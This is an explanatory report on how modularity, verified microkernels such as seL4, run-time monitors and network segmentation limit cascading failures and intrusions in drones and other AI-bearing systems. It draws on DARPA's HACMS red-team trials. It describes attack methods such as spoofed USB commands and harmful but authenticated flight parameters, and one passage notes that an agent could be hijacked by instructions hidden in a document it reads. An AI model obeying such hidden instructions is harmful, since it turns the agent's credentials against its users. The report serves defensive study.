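# Does modular design limit cascading failure and cyber-attack damage in AI systems?

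## What splitting a system into parts is meant to achieve

Modular design means building a system from parts that each do one defined job and interact only through agreed channels. Ships have watertight compartments, houses have separate electrical circuits, and large computer programs consist of hundreds of separately written pieces. Engineers split systems so that teams can work in parallel, a new part can replace an old one, and nobody has to understand the whole at once. They also do it for safety, because if a part breaks or an intruder takes it over, the division should keep the damage from spreading. It is an open question how well this works in AI systems, including those in weapons and military command, and against which failures.

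### The terms

In a small surveillance drone, the vision software picks out vehicles in the camera image, a second program plans the route, and a third runs the radio. Each is a *module*, a part of a system that does a defined job and interacts with other parts only through an interface. An *interface* is the agreed set of messages, data or commands that may pass between two modules. The interface between the vision software and the route planner might allow only a list of map positions, sent ten times a second.

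*Coupling* is how strongly and quickly a change in one module affects another. The coupling is tight if the planner halts the moment a list fails to arrive, and loose if the drone can fly for a minute on the last good list, because that gives a person or a backup program time to step in.

In a *cascading failure*, the loss of one part causes the loss of others in turn. When a power line fails, for example, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which then overload and fail as well. On the tightly coupled drone, a crash of the vision software halts the planner, which brings the drone down. *Containment* means keeping the effects of a fault or intrusion inside the module where it began.

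*Reach* is the set of other modules that a failed or compromised module can affect. It depends on everything the module is able to do, which is often more than it does in normal service. For example, the vision software normally sends positions to the planner. But if it also shares memory with the radio program, or if its files include the password to the ground station, an intruder who controls it can also get into the radio program or the ground station, even though a diagram of normal traffic would not show these links.

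### Where the expectation of containment comes from

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system "nearly decomposable" when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles start at very different temperatures. After several hours the temperature is almost even within each room, though the rooms still differ from one another. After several days it is almost even throughout the building. For cubicles of equal size, the temperature $T_i$ of cubicle $i$ follows

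$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i),$$

where $r_{ij}$ measures how easily heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$. It is large for neighbours in the same room. For neighbours in different rooms it is no larger than some small number $\varepsilon$, and for cubicles with no common wall it is zero. From this pattern Simon drew two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so that one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building.

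The result gives only limited assurance about failures, because a smaller $\varepsilon$ delays the mixing but does not change the temperature the building eventually reaches. Similarly, a weak connection slows a failure, but contains it only if someone uses the delay to repair the fault or cut the link. A computer worm also copies itself and so does not weaken as it spreads, whereas the heat from one hot room warms a large building only slightly. Simon noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over great distances, so physical separation is poor evidence of weak coupling. He also made an exception for economies, where consumption is strongly linked to most of the other sectors.

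The same paper contains a parable that comes closer to containment. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of about 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses about five parts' worth of work per interruption, while Tempus loses about a hundred. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch if there is a 1% chance of interruption at each part. But the parable is about assembly. Hora's watch needs all its subassemblies to run, so a single broken one may stop it, just as a broken part stops Tempus's watch.

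In software, the classic source, *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), aims to make programs easier to change rather than to contain failures or attacks. Parnas divided a small indexing program in two ways. The conventional division made a module of each processing step (reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing). The other followed a principle he called information hiding, under which each module conceals one design decision that is likely to change. If the programmers later decide to stop keeping every line of text in main memory, they must alter every module under the conventional division, but only the module that stores lines under information hiding.

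Parnas listed three benefits that people expected of modular programming: shorter development time, flexibility and comprehensibility. Containing faults in a running program was not among them. He noted that the two versions of his program could conceivably be identical after assembly, and that, with the efficient implementation he recommended, the separation between modules "may not be clear in the final code". In *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, Parnas, Clements and Weiss described the flight software of the A-7E, a US Navy attack aircraft. They defined a module as a work assignment for a programmer or a team, and found "no simple relation" between modules and the processes into which the software divides when it runs. Such a boundary can limit how much of the code a programmer's revision affects, but it doesn't stop a stray memory write or an intruder's code from reaching anything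 the program itself can reach.

Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) soon extended the expectation of containment from changes to errors. They wrote that minimising the connections between modules also minimises the paths along which "changes and errors can propagate" into the rest of the system. Their example still concerned programming, though, with a change to one part causing errors in another and so forcing a further change.

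Connections between modules are also hard to count. In a 1971 paper, Parnas argued that they consist of the assumptions each module makes about the others, and warned against equating them with calls, parameters and shared data. A later commentary, *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), rewords the paper for web services. In his slides *Modularization by Information Hiding*, Parnas describes a compiler expert and a database expert who agreed on a data format over lunch and wrote it on a napkin. The format later changed, but nobody updated the napkin, and the two components stopped working together.

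Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, sorted technologies by interactive complexity and coupling in *Normal Accidents* (1984), and later summarised the scheme in *Accidents, Normal*. In a linear system such as an assembly line, a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. In a complex system such as a chemical plant, waste heat from one stage may warm an earlier stage, and small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tightly coupled processes allow no delay, run in a fixed order and leave little slack in supplies or staff, so a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. Complexity and coupling vary separately. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one. Perrow classed nuclear plants and weapon systems as both complex and tightly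 coupled, and held that some accidents in such systems are unavoidable.

His scheme shows that the programmer's idea of modularity leaves out how modules depend on each other at run time. A program can hide every design decision, as Parnas advised, and still stop when one routine fails to return an answer. Its modules can be maintained independently but are tightly coupled when the program runs, and only that coupling matters for containment.

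### What people mean by modular AI

At least four different arrangements go by the name of modular AI, and a boundary means something different in each.

A *pipeline of trained components* passes data through a sequence of models. One might detect objects in an image, the next classify them and another predict where they will move. The interface is usually numerical, and engineers may train and replace each model separately. But the models depend on one another statistically, because each has learned from a particular kind of data. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, point out that a change upstream shifts the data that later components receive and can invalidate what they have learned. The accuracy of the whole system can therefore fall even if nothing crashes and every message has the correct format.

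A *group of language-model agents* divides work among programs called agents, each of which uses a language model to choose actions, call tools and exchange messages. Often an orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, assigns the tasks and combines the results. The interface between agents is mostly ordinary text, which is very hard to restrict to an agreed set of messages because a sentence can contain a fact, a mistake or an instruction. Schuler and colleagues observe that in systems built from chained prompts, the rules for what may pass between steps tend to stay buried in the prompts and in ad-hoc checks. They propose explicit connectors that check each item against a declared type and a versioned set of rules, and record the decision. They say such a connector makes the declared interface checkable but does not guarantee that the reasoning in later steps is sound.

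An *AI component inside conventional software* is one learned part among many hand-written ones, such as an image classifier in an aircraft's mission computer. The surrounding code can limit what the component's output is allowed to do. Designers may add a run-time monitor, a simple trusted component that watches a complex one and overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit. Formal guarantees are most plausible in this kind of system. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2022), in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, studied the decision graphs that select actions for robots and drones. They defined a module as a group of nodes that presents one fixed interface to the rest of the graph. They proved that modifying a module has no greater flow-on effects than modifying a single action, and used a solar-powered reconnaissance drone to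 show how engineers can re-verify only the modules they have changed. The theorem covers revisions to a design, and it limits their flow-on effects only to those of modifying a single action, when one bad action can be enough to lose an aircraft.

A *fleet of separate machines*, such as a group of drones, has the most visible boundaries. Each machine has its own body, battery and processor, and a fire in one does not spread to the next. But the machines may exchange messages by radio, depend on the same navigation signals and run copies of the same model.

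Researchers also use "module" to mean a group of units or a subnetwork that specialises in some task within a single neural network. This report does not cover modules of that kind. Schuler and colleagues describe end-to-end training as adjusting a network's internal representations and its final choice of output together against one overall objective. Specialised regions may well form in such a network, but there is no stated interface where an engineer could inspect or block what passes between them.

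### Ten modules in place of one

A small calculation shows what a division can achieve when it works perfectly. Suppose a single system has a 5% chance of total loss during a mission. Designers replace it with ten modules, each worth a tenth of the whole. Each has its own 5% chance of loss, independently of the others. The chance of losing exactly $k$ modules is then

$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{10-k}.$$

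| Modules lost | Chance | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59.9% | 0 |
| one | 31.5% | 10% |
| two | 7.5% | 20% |
| three or more | 1.2% | 30% or more |

Splitting the system into ten modules, each with a tenth of the value and a 5% risk of loss, changes the distribution of losses but leaves the expected loss at 5% of the total value. The chance of losing everything falls from 5% to $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion, while the chance of losing something rises from 5% to about 40%.

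Whether that is a good trade depends on what the mission can do without. If ten drones each search a tenth of an area, losing one leaves nine tenths of the search intact. If the ten modules are stages of a pipeline and the mission needs every stage, the mission has a 40% chance of failing, eight times that of the original system. A design that can tolerate only one loss still fails more often than the single system, because two or more modules fail in 8.6% of missions, compared with the single system's 5% failure rate. The design has to tolerate the loss of any two modules to do better, which lowers its failure rate to 1.2%.

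It is often reasonable to expect a small module to be more reliable than the large system it helps to replace, since it has less to go wrong. But if the mission needs all ten modules, each module's risk of failure has to drop to about 0.5% just to match the original 5%, and the links between the modules are new parts that can also fail.

The favourable figures also depend on the modules failing independently. If one flaw brings down all ten together, the chance of total loss is back at 5%, the same as for an undivided system.

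The calculation therefore assumes that a failure in one module does not affect the other nine, but engineers have to make that true. They can judge any mechanism for doing so, such as a protected region of memory, a firewall between networks or a filter on messages, by asking three questions. The first is what the boundary blocks, since a barrier against stray memory writes may do nothing to stop a false report. The second is what must still cross the boundary. The drone's planner needs positions from the vision software, and a channel that can carry a true position can also carry a false one. The third is what the parts on either side share, such as a power supply, a password, a supplier or a trained model.

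## Isolation enforced inside one machine

On a small drone, the vision software, the route planner and the radio program may all run on one processor and keep their data on one memory chip, with no physical barrier between them. If any program could read or write any address, a fault in the vision software could overwrite the planner's waypoints, and an intruder who controlled that software could read the radio's encryption keys. The *kernel*, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, has to keep the programs separate.

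In a monolithic kernel such as Linux, the drivers, file systems and network software all run inside the kernel, with full control of the machine. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) puts the Linux kernel at 26 million lines of code. A serious bug in any of that code can expose the whole machine. A *microkernel* contains only a few basic functions. Everything else runs as ordinary programs, each in its own *partition*, a share of memory and processor time that other programs cannot access.

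### How a kernel keeps programs apart

Memory protection relies on address translation. Each program uses its own set of addresses, which the processor converts to the memory chip's real ones through a table that the kernel maintains for that program. If the vision software's table has no entry leading to the planner's data, the vision software cannot reach it. When the vision software tries an address without an entry, the processor halts it and passes control to the kernel. Programs cannot edit these tables, because the processor accepts changes only from code running in its privileged mode. Many devices, such as network cards, write to memory directly, so a separate translation unit in the hardware has to restrict them as well.

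A program that cannot touch the planner's memory could still keep the planner from running by never giving up the processor. To prevent this, a hardware timer interrupts whichever program is running, and the kernel chooses the next one. Under a strict schedule, the planner might get 20 milliseconds in every 100, however busy the vision software is. The kernel's own operations must also finish within a known time, or they could use up some of the planner's time.

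The programs still have to exchange data, and the kernel controls each channel separately. In a microkernel called seL4, a program can send a message only if it holds a *capability*, which combines a reference to a particular object with a set of rights over it. The kernel stores all the capabilities, so a program cannot forge one. The vision software might hold a capability to send to the planner's mailbox and none for the radio. To deliver a list of positions, it asks the kernel to send the list, and the kernel checks the capability before passing the message on. An intruder who takes over the vision software can use only that channel.

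All of this depends on the kernel being correct. The *trusted computing base* is the code that must work for a security property to hold. Engineers try to keep it small because large programs contain many mistakes. Assuming an optimistic rate of one fault per 2,000 lines, Biggs and colleagues estimated that the Linux kernel has about 13,000 faults. The same rate would give about five in the 10,000 lines of the seL4 kernel.

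The computer scientist John Rushby set the standard for such designs in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981). Under what he called a *separation kernel*, programs on one machine should behave as if each had its own machine, connected by wires only where the designer had put them. He later applied the idea to aircraft in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999). Aircraft makers had begun to run several functions on a shared computer instead of giving each function its own. Separate computers stop many faults from spreading because they share so little, and Rushby said a partitioned computer should contain faults as well as separate ones would.

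### What the seL4 proofs establish

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes machine-checked proofs about the seL4 kernel. The basic proof shows that the kernel's C code behaves only as its formal specification allows. Later proofs build on it to show that no program can gain permissions beyond those in the access policy, or change data that the policy does not allow it to change. If the vision software holds only the right to send to the planner, it can alter nothing outside itself except the planner's message buffer and the planner's running state (waiting or ready, for example). With stricter settings, no program can learn about another without permission, except through timing. For one processor family, ARMv7, the proofs extend to the binary code that the machine runs.

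These results assume that the hardware behaves as specified. They also depend on the policy, because the kernel enforces whatever policy the designer supplies. If the designer mistakenly lets the camera software write to the planner's memory, the kernel will allow it. Such a system has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities when running, and one wrong setting can break the isolation. Klein and colleagues therefore generate the settings from a description of the components and their connections, along with a proof that the settings match the description. A start-up program then installs the settings. When they wrote, the proof that it does so correctly covered a precise model of the program but not yet its code.

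### The Unmanned Little Bird

The closest thing to a controlled test on a military aircraft comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Its main test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. One of the helicopter's two computers controls its flight. The other, the mission computer, communicates with the ground station and manages the camera. It originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux.

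In 2013 a red team, professional hackers hired to attack the system, examined the helicopter in its existing state. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the team broke in within an hour through configuration and memory problems in third-party components. Klein and colleagues add that the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

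Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, describes the redesign. Engineers put seL4 on the mission computer and split its software into partitions. They rewrote the flight-related part in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors. The camera control and the data recorder stayed largely unchanged, each in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Linux. New components checked that commands came from an authenticated ground station with the authority to give them. Another new component enforced a geo-fence, a boundary that the helicopter must not cross. The flight computer kept a commercial operating system without comparable proofs, which the designers accepted because outsiders could reach it only through the mission computer.

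According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team then had six weeks to attack the new system and failed. Next, the programme gave the team access to the camera partition. Klein and colleagues specify that the team had full administrator rights there, as well as all the code and documentation. The attackers could neither get out of the partition nor disrupt anything beyond it.

The final demonstration, on 9 February 2017, tested two attacks in flight. In one, a device plugged into the data recorder's USB socket imitated a keyboard and repeatedly sent commands to fold the camera away. This disabled the camera on the old software, which had no internal barriers, but on the new software the attack stayed within the data recorder's partition.

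For the other attack, Boeing engineers altered the camera software to imitate sabotage by a supplier. In one flight mode, the helicopter circles whatever point the camera is aimed at, and the altered software reported a false point on a mountain just outside the geo-fence. The partitions could not stop this, because the camera software is supposed to report that point and did so over an authorised channel. The geo-fence component stopped the attack by continually comparing the helicopter's position and velocity with the boundary and ordering the helicopter to circle before it crossed. A false point well inside the boundary would have passed this check.

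The redesign also introduced a safer programming language, authentication and new checks, so the before-and-after comparison does not show how much the partitions contributed. The trial that began inside the camera partition is better evidence for isolation, because the attackers already controlled one module and tried to spread from there. The USB attack is also better evidence, because the same virus attacked software with and without internal barriers.

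The evidence is still narrow. The detailed accounts cover only this helicopter and one quadcopter, although DARPA also mentions satellites, self-driving trucks and a public challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON in which attackers failed. The red team worked with the developers throughout as "friendly adversaries", so the final design already reflected its earlier findings. The team assessed the re-engineered parts of the software. Cofer and colleagues did not guarantee that commands would get through radio jamming. All these accounts come from the sponsor or the participants, and even the red team, in its favourable final report, claimed resilience only against "most forms of attack".

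DARPA's summary overstates both the strength of the security proof and the danger to the two test pilots. DARPA says the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the partition. But Klein and colleagues list the full chain of proofs only for ARMv7 processors, and the redesigned mission computer had an Intel processor, so the kernel that flew probably lacked part of that chain. DARPA also presents the flight as a risk to the pilots' lives, but Rockwell Collins points out that the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and fly by hand.

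### Known Linux vulnerabilities under a different design

The HACMS tests covered a limited set of attacks on one architecture. Biggs and colleagues took a broader view, considering all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical by late 2017. They assessed how each would have affected an application running on a hypothetical operating system with the same functions as Linux but built on the seL4 microkernel. The application, also hypothetical, needed the network, file storage and the display. Two of the researchers judged each vulnerability separately, and the third settled disagreements. They set aside three cases for lack of information.

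| Effect under the imagined design | Vulnerabilities | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by a microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the kernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can still disable a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

A verified microkernel would therefore have eliminated 40% of the vulnerabilities and brought 96% below the critical rating. One of those eliminated was a bug in a driver for wireless peripherals that let a crafted network packet crash Linux or perhaps take it over. On a microkernel, the driver would have run as a separate program with little access to anything else. The microkernel would not have reduced the severity of a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver that let attackers replace the phone's firmware, because firmware runs before the kernel starts and can undermine even a verified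 one.

These are expert judgements about a system that nobody had built, made by researchers from the institution that developed seL4. The researchers assumed a well-designed application that, for example, encrypts whatever it sends over the network. The paper also rates one file-system flaw inconsistently. Its discussion concludes that an attacker could only interrupt the service, but its full table lists the flaw as also exposing and altering data. The researchers' nine-point margin of error accounts for the small number of cases, but not for any bias they shared in judging them.

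The 96% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Biggs and colleagues reasoned that a flaw confined to one service can't be critical if it no longer compromises the whole system. In 43 of those 107 cases, the attacker can still steal or falsify data. If the falsified data were the positions a drone's planner uses to navigate, the loss could be total whatever the flaw's rating. The 40% is the safer figure to quote for complete protection, though like the 96% it ignores any new bugs in the replacement system.

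### Costs, and the work since 2017

Under a microkernel, a program has to exchange messages with another program to read a file, instead of calling the kernel once. Early microkernels were slow enough to make commercial projects fail. On seL4's family of kernels, a message and its reply typically take 500 to 800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond.

Isolation can add much more overhead when it is retrofitted to an existing system. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran two widely used drone autopilots in simulation and moved the network software into its own partition. Average message delay rose from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds for PX4 and from 3.4 to 3.8 milliseconds for ArduPilot, though the ArduPilot difference was within measurement error. Each autopilot needed about 32 megabytes more memory. The researchers attributed much of the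 delay to how their virtual machines check for new messages, and found that the simulated drones remained reliably controllable.

The engineering effort is harder to reduce. By DARPA's count, HACMS engineers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. On the helicopter, they had to replace the mission computer's processor because it lacked the hardware support for virtual machines that seL4 requires. Rockwell Collins names device drivers as the largest source of delay and risk. The kernel's proofs do not cover drivers, because hardware makers rarely supply an accurate formal model of how a device behaves. One high-priority driver failed to clear a signal from its device, so the signal kept recurring and the quadcopter's task schedule slipped until the system failed. The fault appeared only under heavy load, and engineers fixed it two weeks before a demonstration. Klein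 and colleagues still maintain that some systems of this kind now cost less to build than they would with traditional testing.

They recommend retrofitting in stages. Engineers first run the old software unchanged in one virtual machine on seL4, then split it across several, and then rewrite the most important parts as small separate programs. They warn that the first stage adds no security by itself and only prepares for the second.

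One of the successor projects was at that first stage in September 2025. Cofer (2025) reported in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* that RapidEdge, software that lets several drones plan and act together, had flown a simulated surveillance mission from inside a virtual machine on seL4. The team ran the software unmodified and exposed a single interface to the outside. This setup lets the kernel control what enters and leaves the virtual machine, but adds no barrier between the functions inside, such as mission management and collision avoidance. RapidEdge needs several processor cores to perform well, but seL4's support for multiple cores was unfinished, so two of RapidEdge's applications ran outside the test machine. The team planned to add a firewall, a behaviour monitor and a separate partition for new functions.

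The same programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary engineers do work that now takes specialists in formal proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes using a language model to turn written requirements into formal specifications, while proof tools check each result and return errors for repair. Without special guidance, the model worked for 33 minutes and did not complete one specification. With rules extracted from a worked example, it produced more than 40 that passed the checks. The test case was the temperature control of an infant incubator, which is far simpler than an aircraft. A version for seL4 with components in Rust was still to come.

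For operational aircraft, there are plans but no published results. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced a roughly 24-month project to apply tools of this kind to the software of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. Regulation does little to encourage their use. According to a panel description in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, certification schemes and public policy still resist requiring formal verification in any meaningful way.

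### Hardware beneath the kernel

Programs that share a processor take turns using its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. By measuring how long a read takes, a program can tell whether the data was in the cache, and from that infer what another program has been doing. This leak, called a *timing channel*, can occur even when the programs exchange no messages and every permission check works. The seL4 proofs do not cover timing channels.

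Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched leaves a trace in the cache. In January 2018 researchers disclosed two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that used these traces to read protected memory. Meltdown made vulnerable processors, mostly from Intel, fetch kernel memory before the permission check took effect, and then recovered the contents from cache timings. Spectre trained the processor to guess wrongly when running a victim program, so that the program's own instructions fetched secret data and left traces of it. Operating system makers removed most kernel memory from ordinary programs' address tables, and chip makers changed later designs, but researchers kept finding variants.

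These attacks read data without changing it, but on a drone they may still let an intruder obtain the radio's encryption key and send commands that pass every authentication check. Another hardware weakness, known as Rowhammer, does change data. Rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, even if those rows belong to other software. Rockwell Collins explicitly excluded Rowhammer and similar hardware attacks from its security claims for the helicopter. Putting the camera software on a separate processor with its own memory would close most of these channels, but it would add weight and use more power.

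### Losing a part that the system needs

Isolating a module does not keep that module working. In an April 2017 demonstration with the HACMS quadcopter, attackers who controlled the camera partition could not read the encryption keys, which they had read on an insecure version. They then started a program that copied itself endlessly. This crashed the partition and its camera software, but flight control and the link to the ground station kept working normally, and the operator restarted the partition within seconds.

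Containment was complete in that test, but a surveillance drone cannot do its job without its camera. A drone that steers by its camera might crash in the seconds before the restart, unless its planner is only loosely coupled to the camera software. Similarly, the loss of a shared service affects every program that uses it. For example, an intruder in a separate network component cannot read or forge properly encrypted commands, but can discard them all.

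### Harmful commands in the correct form

An intruder can try to attack a program through any channel that is allowed to send it messages. The program uses code called a parser to convert each message into its own data structures, and an error in the parser can let an intruder take over the program with a malformed message. DARPA attributes nearly 80% of catalogued software vulnerabilities to components such as parsers. An intruder who takes over the planner gains its permissions without breaking any of the kernel's rules. Limiting the kinds of data a channel can carry reduces the danger. The quadcopter's camera partition could pass only the coordinates of boxes drawn around detected objects to the rest of the system. This restriction doesn't block wrong coordinates, because they have the same format as correct ones.

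Amorim and colleagues studied commands that are properly formed and authenticated but harm the aircraft. Their attacker controls both the ground station and the drone's network software. One example involves the limit on how fast a drone may pitch its nose up or down, which PX4 sets at 220 degrees per second by default and allows to go up to 1,800. Earlier research had shown that a limit of 221 is enough to crash the drone when certain other settings are high, even though each setting is within its permitted range. In another example, the attacker orders ArduPilot to open the parachute while the drone is climbing, which its documentation forbids but its software did not prevent. The last example exploits a mismatch between the number of waypoints announced and the number sent, which can leave old waypoints in memory for a later flight.

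Partitions don't stop these attacks, because the commands travel from the radio to the flight software as the designers intended. Amorim and colleagues added a run-time monitor that checks each command against written rules before the flight software receives it. A rule might allow the parachute command only when the drone is above a minimum height and not climbing. The monitor still needs the partition, because an intruder who controlled the whole operating system could route commands around the monitor. It caught all three attacks and added about a quarter of a millisecond to the average delay. However, the researchers had written its rules with these attacks in mind, so the result doesn't show how many unforeseen commands would get through.

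Stricter rules can also block something the operator needs. A skilled pilot might open the parachute when the rules forbid it, to slow the drone before a head-on collision. The HACMS designers put no restrictions on authorised users in their security requirements, because a military operator may have good reason to crash the aircraft. They conceded that if an attacker takes over such a user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible".

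## Network segmentation and movement between parts

A kernel can keep an intruder inside one program on one machine. But a drone's ground station is usually a network of machines that log in to one another, install updates from a central server and answer one another's requests. An intruder who controls one machine can use these logins, updates and requests to take over others, which security specialists call *lateral movement*.

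### How one machine leads to the next

A ground station might have a planning laptop, a map server, and a maintenance server that sends software updates to both of them and to ten drones. An intruder could take over the laptop, perhaps through an email attachment.

The laptop probably stores credentials, because people and programs often save passwords and digital keys. If it stores the map server's password, the intruder can log in as any planner would, without exploiting a software flaw. Shared administration is more dangerous because a few accounts and servers control everything else. If an administrator once logged in to the laptop to fix a fault and left a usable credential behind, the intruder gains the administrator's permissions.

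Damage can also spread through software updates, because the drones install whatever the maintenance server sends. Whoever controls that server can put a program on all ten, and an accidentally faulty update would reach them the same way. A useful network also has to allow some traffic between its parts. The map server must answer the laptop's requests, and a flaw in the code that reads them may let the intruder in.

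Each of these is a *trust relationship*, a permission, credential or habit of acceptance by which one module acts on what another sends. Together they form a directed graph. Draw a point for every machine or account, and an arrow from $u$ to $v$ if control of $u$ is enough to gain control of $v$. The reach of $u$ is then

$$R(u) = \{\,v \neq u : \text{a path of arrows leads from } u \text{ to } v\,\}.$$

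Suppose the laptop at first has one arrow, to the map server, and the map server has none. The laptop's reach is one machine. The maintenance server has arrows to the laptop, the map server and the drones, but an intruder on the laptop can't use them because no arrow leads from the laptop to the maintenance server. If the administrator then leaves the maintenance server's password on the laptop, that adds the missing arrow, and the laptop's reach grows from one machine to all twelve of the others.

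The graph is a simplification. A single arrow cannot represent a login that requires both a password and a confirmation on someone's phone, because that login depends on two things at once. Arrows also appear and disappear as people log in and out.

The same diagram can represent a language-model agent. If the agent has credentials for the mail system, the code repository and the customer database, the diagram shows an arrow from the agent to each. Anyone who gains control of the agent, for instance through instructions hidden in a document it reads, can reach all three.

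### Removing arrows

*Segmentation* means dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them, usually with firewalls. *Least privilege* means giving each person, program and machine only the permissions that its task requires. Both remove routes from one machine to another. In a network of 100 machines with no such restrictions, each machine can reach the other 99. Dividing the network into four completely closed zones of 25 machines cuts that number to 24.

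Few real zones are completely closed. Suppose all 100 machines still take updates from one maintenance server, and one machine stores that server's password. All 25 machines in its zone can then reach the whole network through that machine and the server. The firewall does not prevent this if its rules permit the login. Segmentation therefore depends on least privilege, and the number of zones is a poor measure of either. One definition that *How segmented is my network?* (2026) reviews is based on how similar or different the machines' access rules are.

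### Four boundaries in a row

Suppose an intruder must cross four boundaries to get from the laptop to the drones' flight commands, and each attempt to cross a boundary succeeds with probability 0.1. With one attempt at each, the chance of crossing all four is $0.1^4 = 0.0001$.

Repeated tries greatly improve an intruder's chances. With thirty tries at each boundary, the intruder has a $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%, chance of getting through a given boundary and about an 84% chance of getting through all four.

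Now suppose that each failed try has a probability $q$ of exposing the intruder and ending the attack. To succeed on a given try, the intruder must have failed every earlier try without being caught, so the chance of crossing one boundary within thirty tries is

$$c = \sum_{k=0}^{29} 0.1\,\bigl[0.9\,(1-q)\bigr]^k .$$

For $q = 0.1$ this is about 53%, and $c^4$ is about 8%.

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Four boundaries crossed | Five boundaries crossed |
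|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 81% |
| 1% | 62% | 55% |
| 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A fifth boundary hardly matters if nobody is watching for intruders. But if one failed attempt in ten exposes the intruder, adding a fifth boundary halves their chances, because they fail more times along the way. Boundaries help mainly by giving defenders time to detect an intrusion, so a defender who never looks at the alerts gets little from them.

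These figures hold only if the four boundaries are independent and exposure ends the attack at once. If one password opens all four, and the intruder has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance of crossing them all at the first attempt is 10%, a thousand times the figure above.

The assumption that repeated tries are independent is more doubtful, and it could make the estimate too low or too high. An intruder who learns from each failure will succeed more often than calculated. But if "10%" means that one boundary in ten has a flaw this intruder can exploit and the other nine have none, thirty tries are no better than one, and the chance of crossing all four boundaries stays at one in ten thousand. A boundary with no usable flaw will stop an intruder however many times they try. This is the argument for the kind of verified isolation that seL4 offers inside a machine, though ordinary networks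 rarely come with such proofs.

### Simulated networks

Wagner, Şahin and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, tested segmentation on a simulated military network in *Quantifying the mission impact of network-level cyber defensive mitigations* (2017). The 250-device network supported an air operations centre, where teams of three turn flight requests into final flight plans over three days. A successful attack made a device unusable until the defenders cleaned it. The researchers ran each design 1,500 times.

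With no internal divisions, devices were available 85.2% of the time and the average mission finished nine days late. With four zones, availability rose to 96.8% and the average delay fell to about nine hours. The true difference in delay may be larger, because the simulation stopped after thirty days and counted each unfinished mission as thirty days late. Availability also became much more predictable, with its standard deviation falling from 0.157 to 0.001.

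Finer division did not reliably improve on the simple four-zone design. The researchers tried four designs that also restricted traffic between machines with similar jobs. All four shortened the delay, to between about ten hours and two and a half days. The best raised availability to 97.2%, but two of the four had slightly lower average availability than the undivided network. The four-zone design scored 0.63 on a combined measure of security and mission delay, and the finer designs scored between 0.34 and 0.62.

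The way infection spreads in the model helps to explain why zones work at all. Inside a zone of $N$ devices, the number infected after time $t$ is

$$I(t) = I(0)\,e^{\beta N t},$$

where $\beta$ is the spreading rate. A zone a quarter of the size has a quarter of the growth rate, so the number of infected devices takes four times as long to double. Meanwhile the defenders periodically clean compromised zones. As with the insulation in Simon's building, the partition slows the spread and somebody has to use the delay.

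The defenders in the simulation had plenty of time to respond. Even the most aggressive attacker took weeks to infect the network, with full infection in less than thirty days in the extreme case. The model also represents spread through software flaws and infection rates but does not include stolen passwords. Its attacks only make devices unavailable, so the availability figures would not reflect an intruder who quietly alters a flight plan.

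*A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* (2021) examines the worst case, in which an attacker can break into six zones of a power grid's control network and picks the most damaging ones. In one test grid, such an attacker could cut off 63.1% of the total electrical load. The best available segmentation reduced that loss by 55.7%, to about 28% of the load, and the attacker gained nothing from the last four break-ins. In another test case, the reduction was 28.6%.

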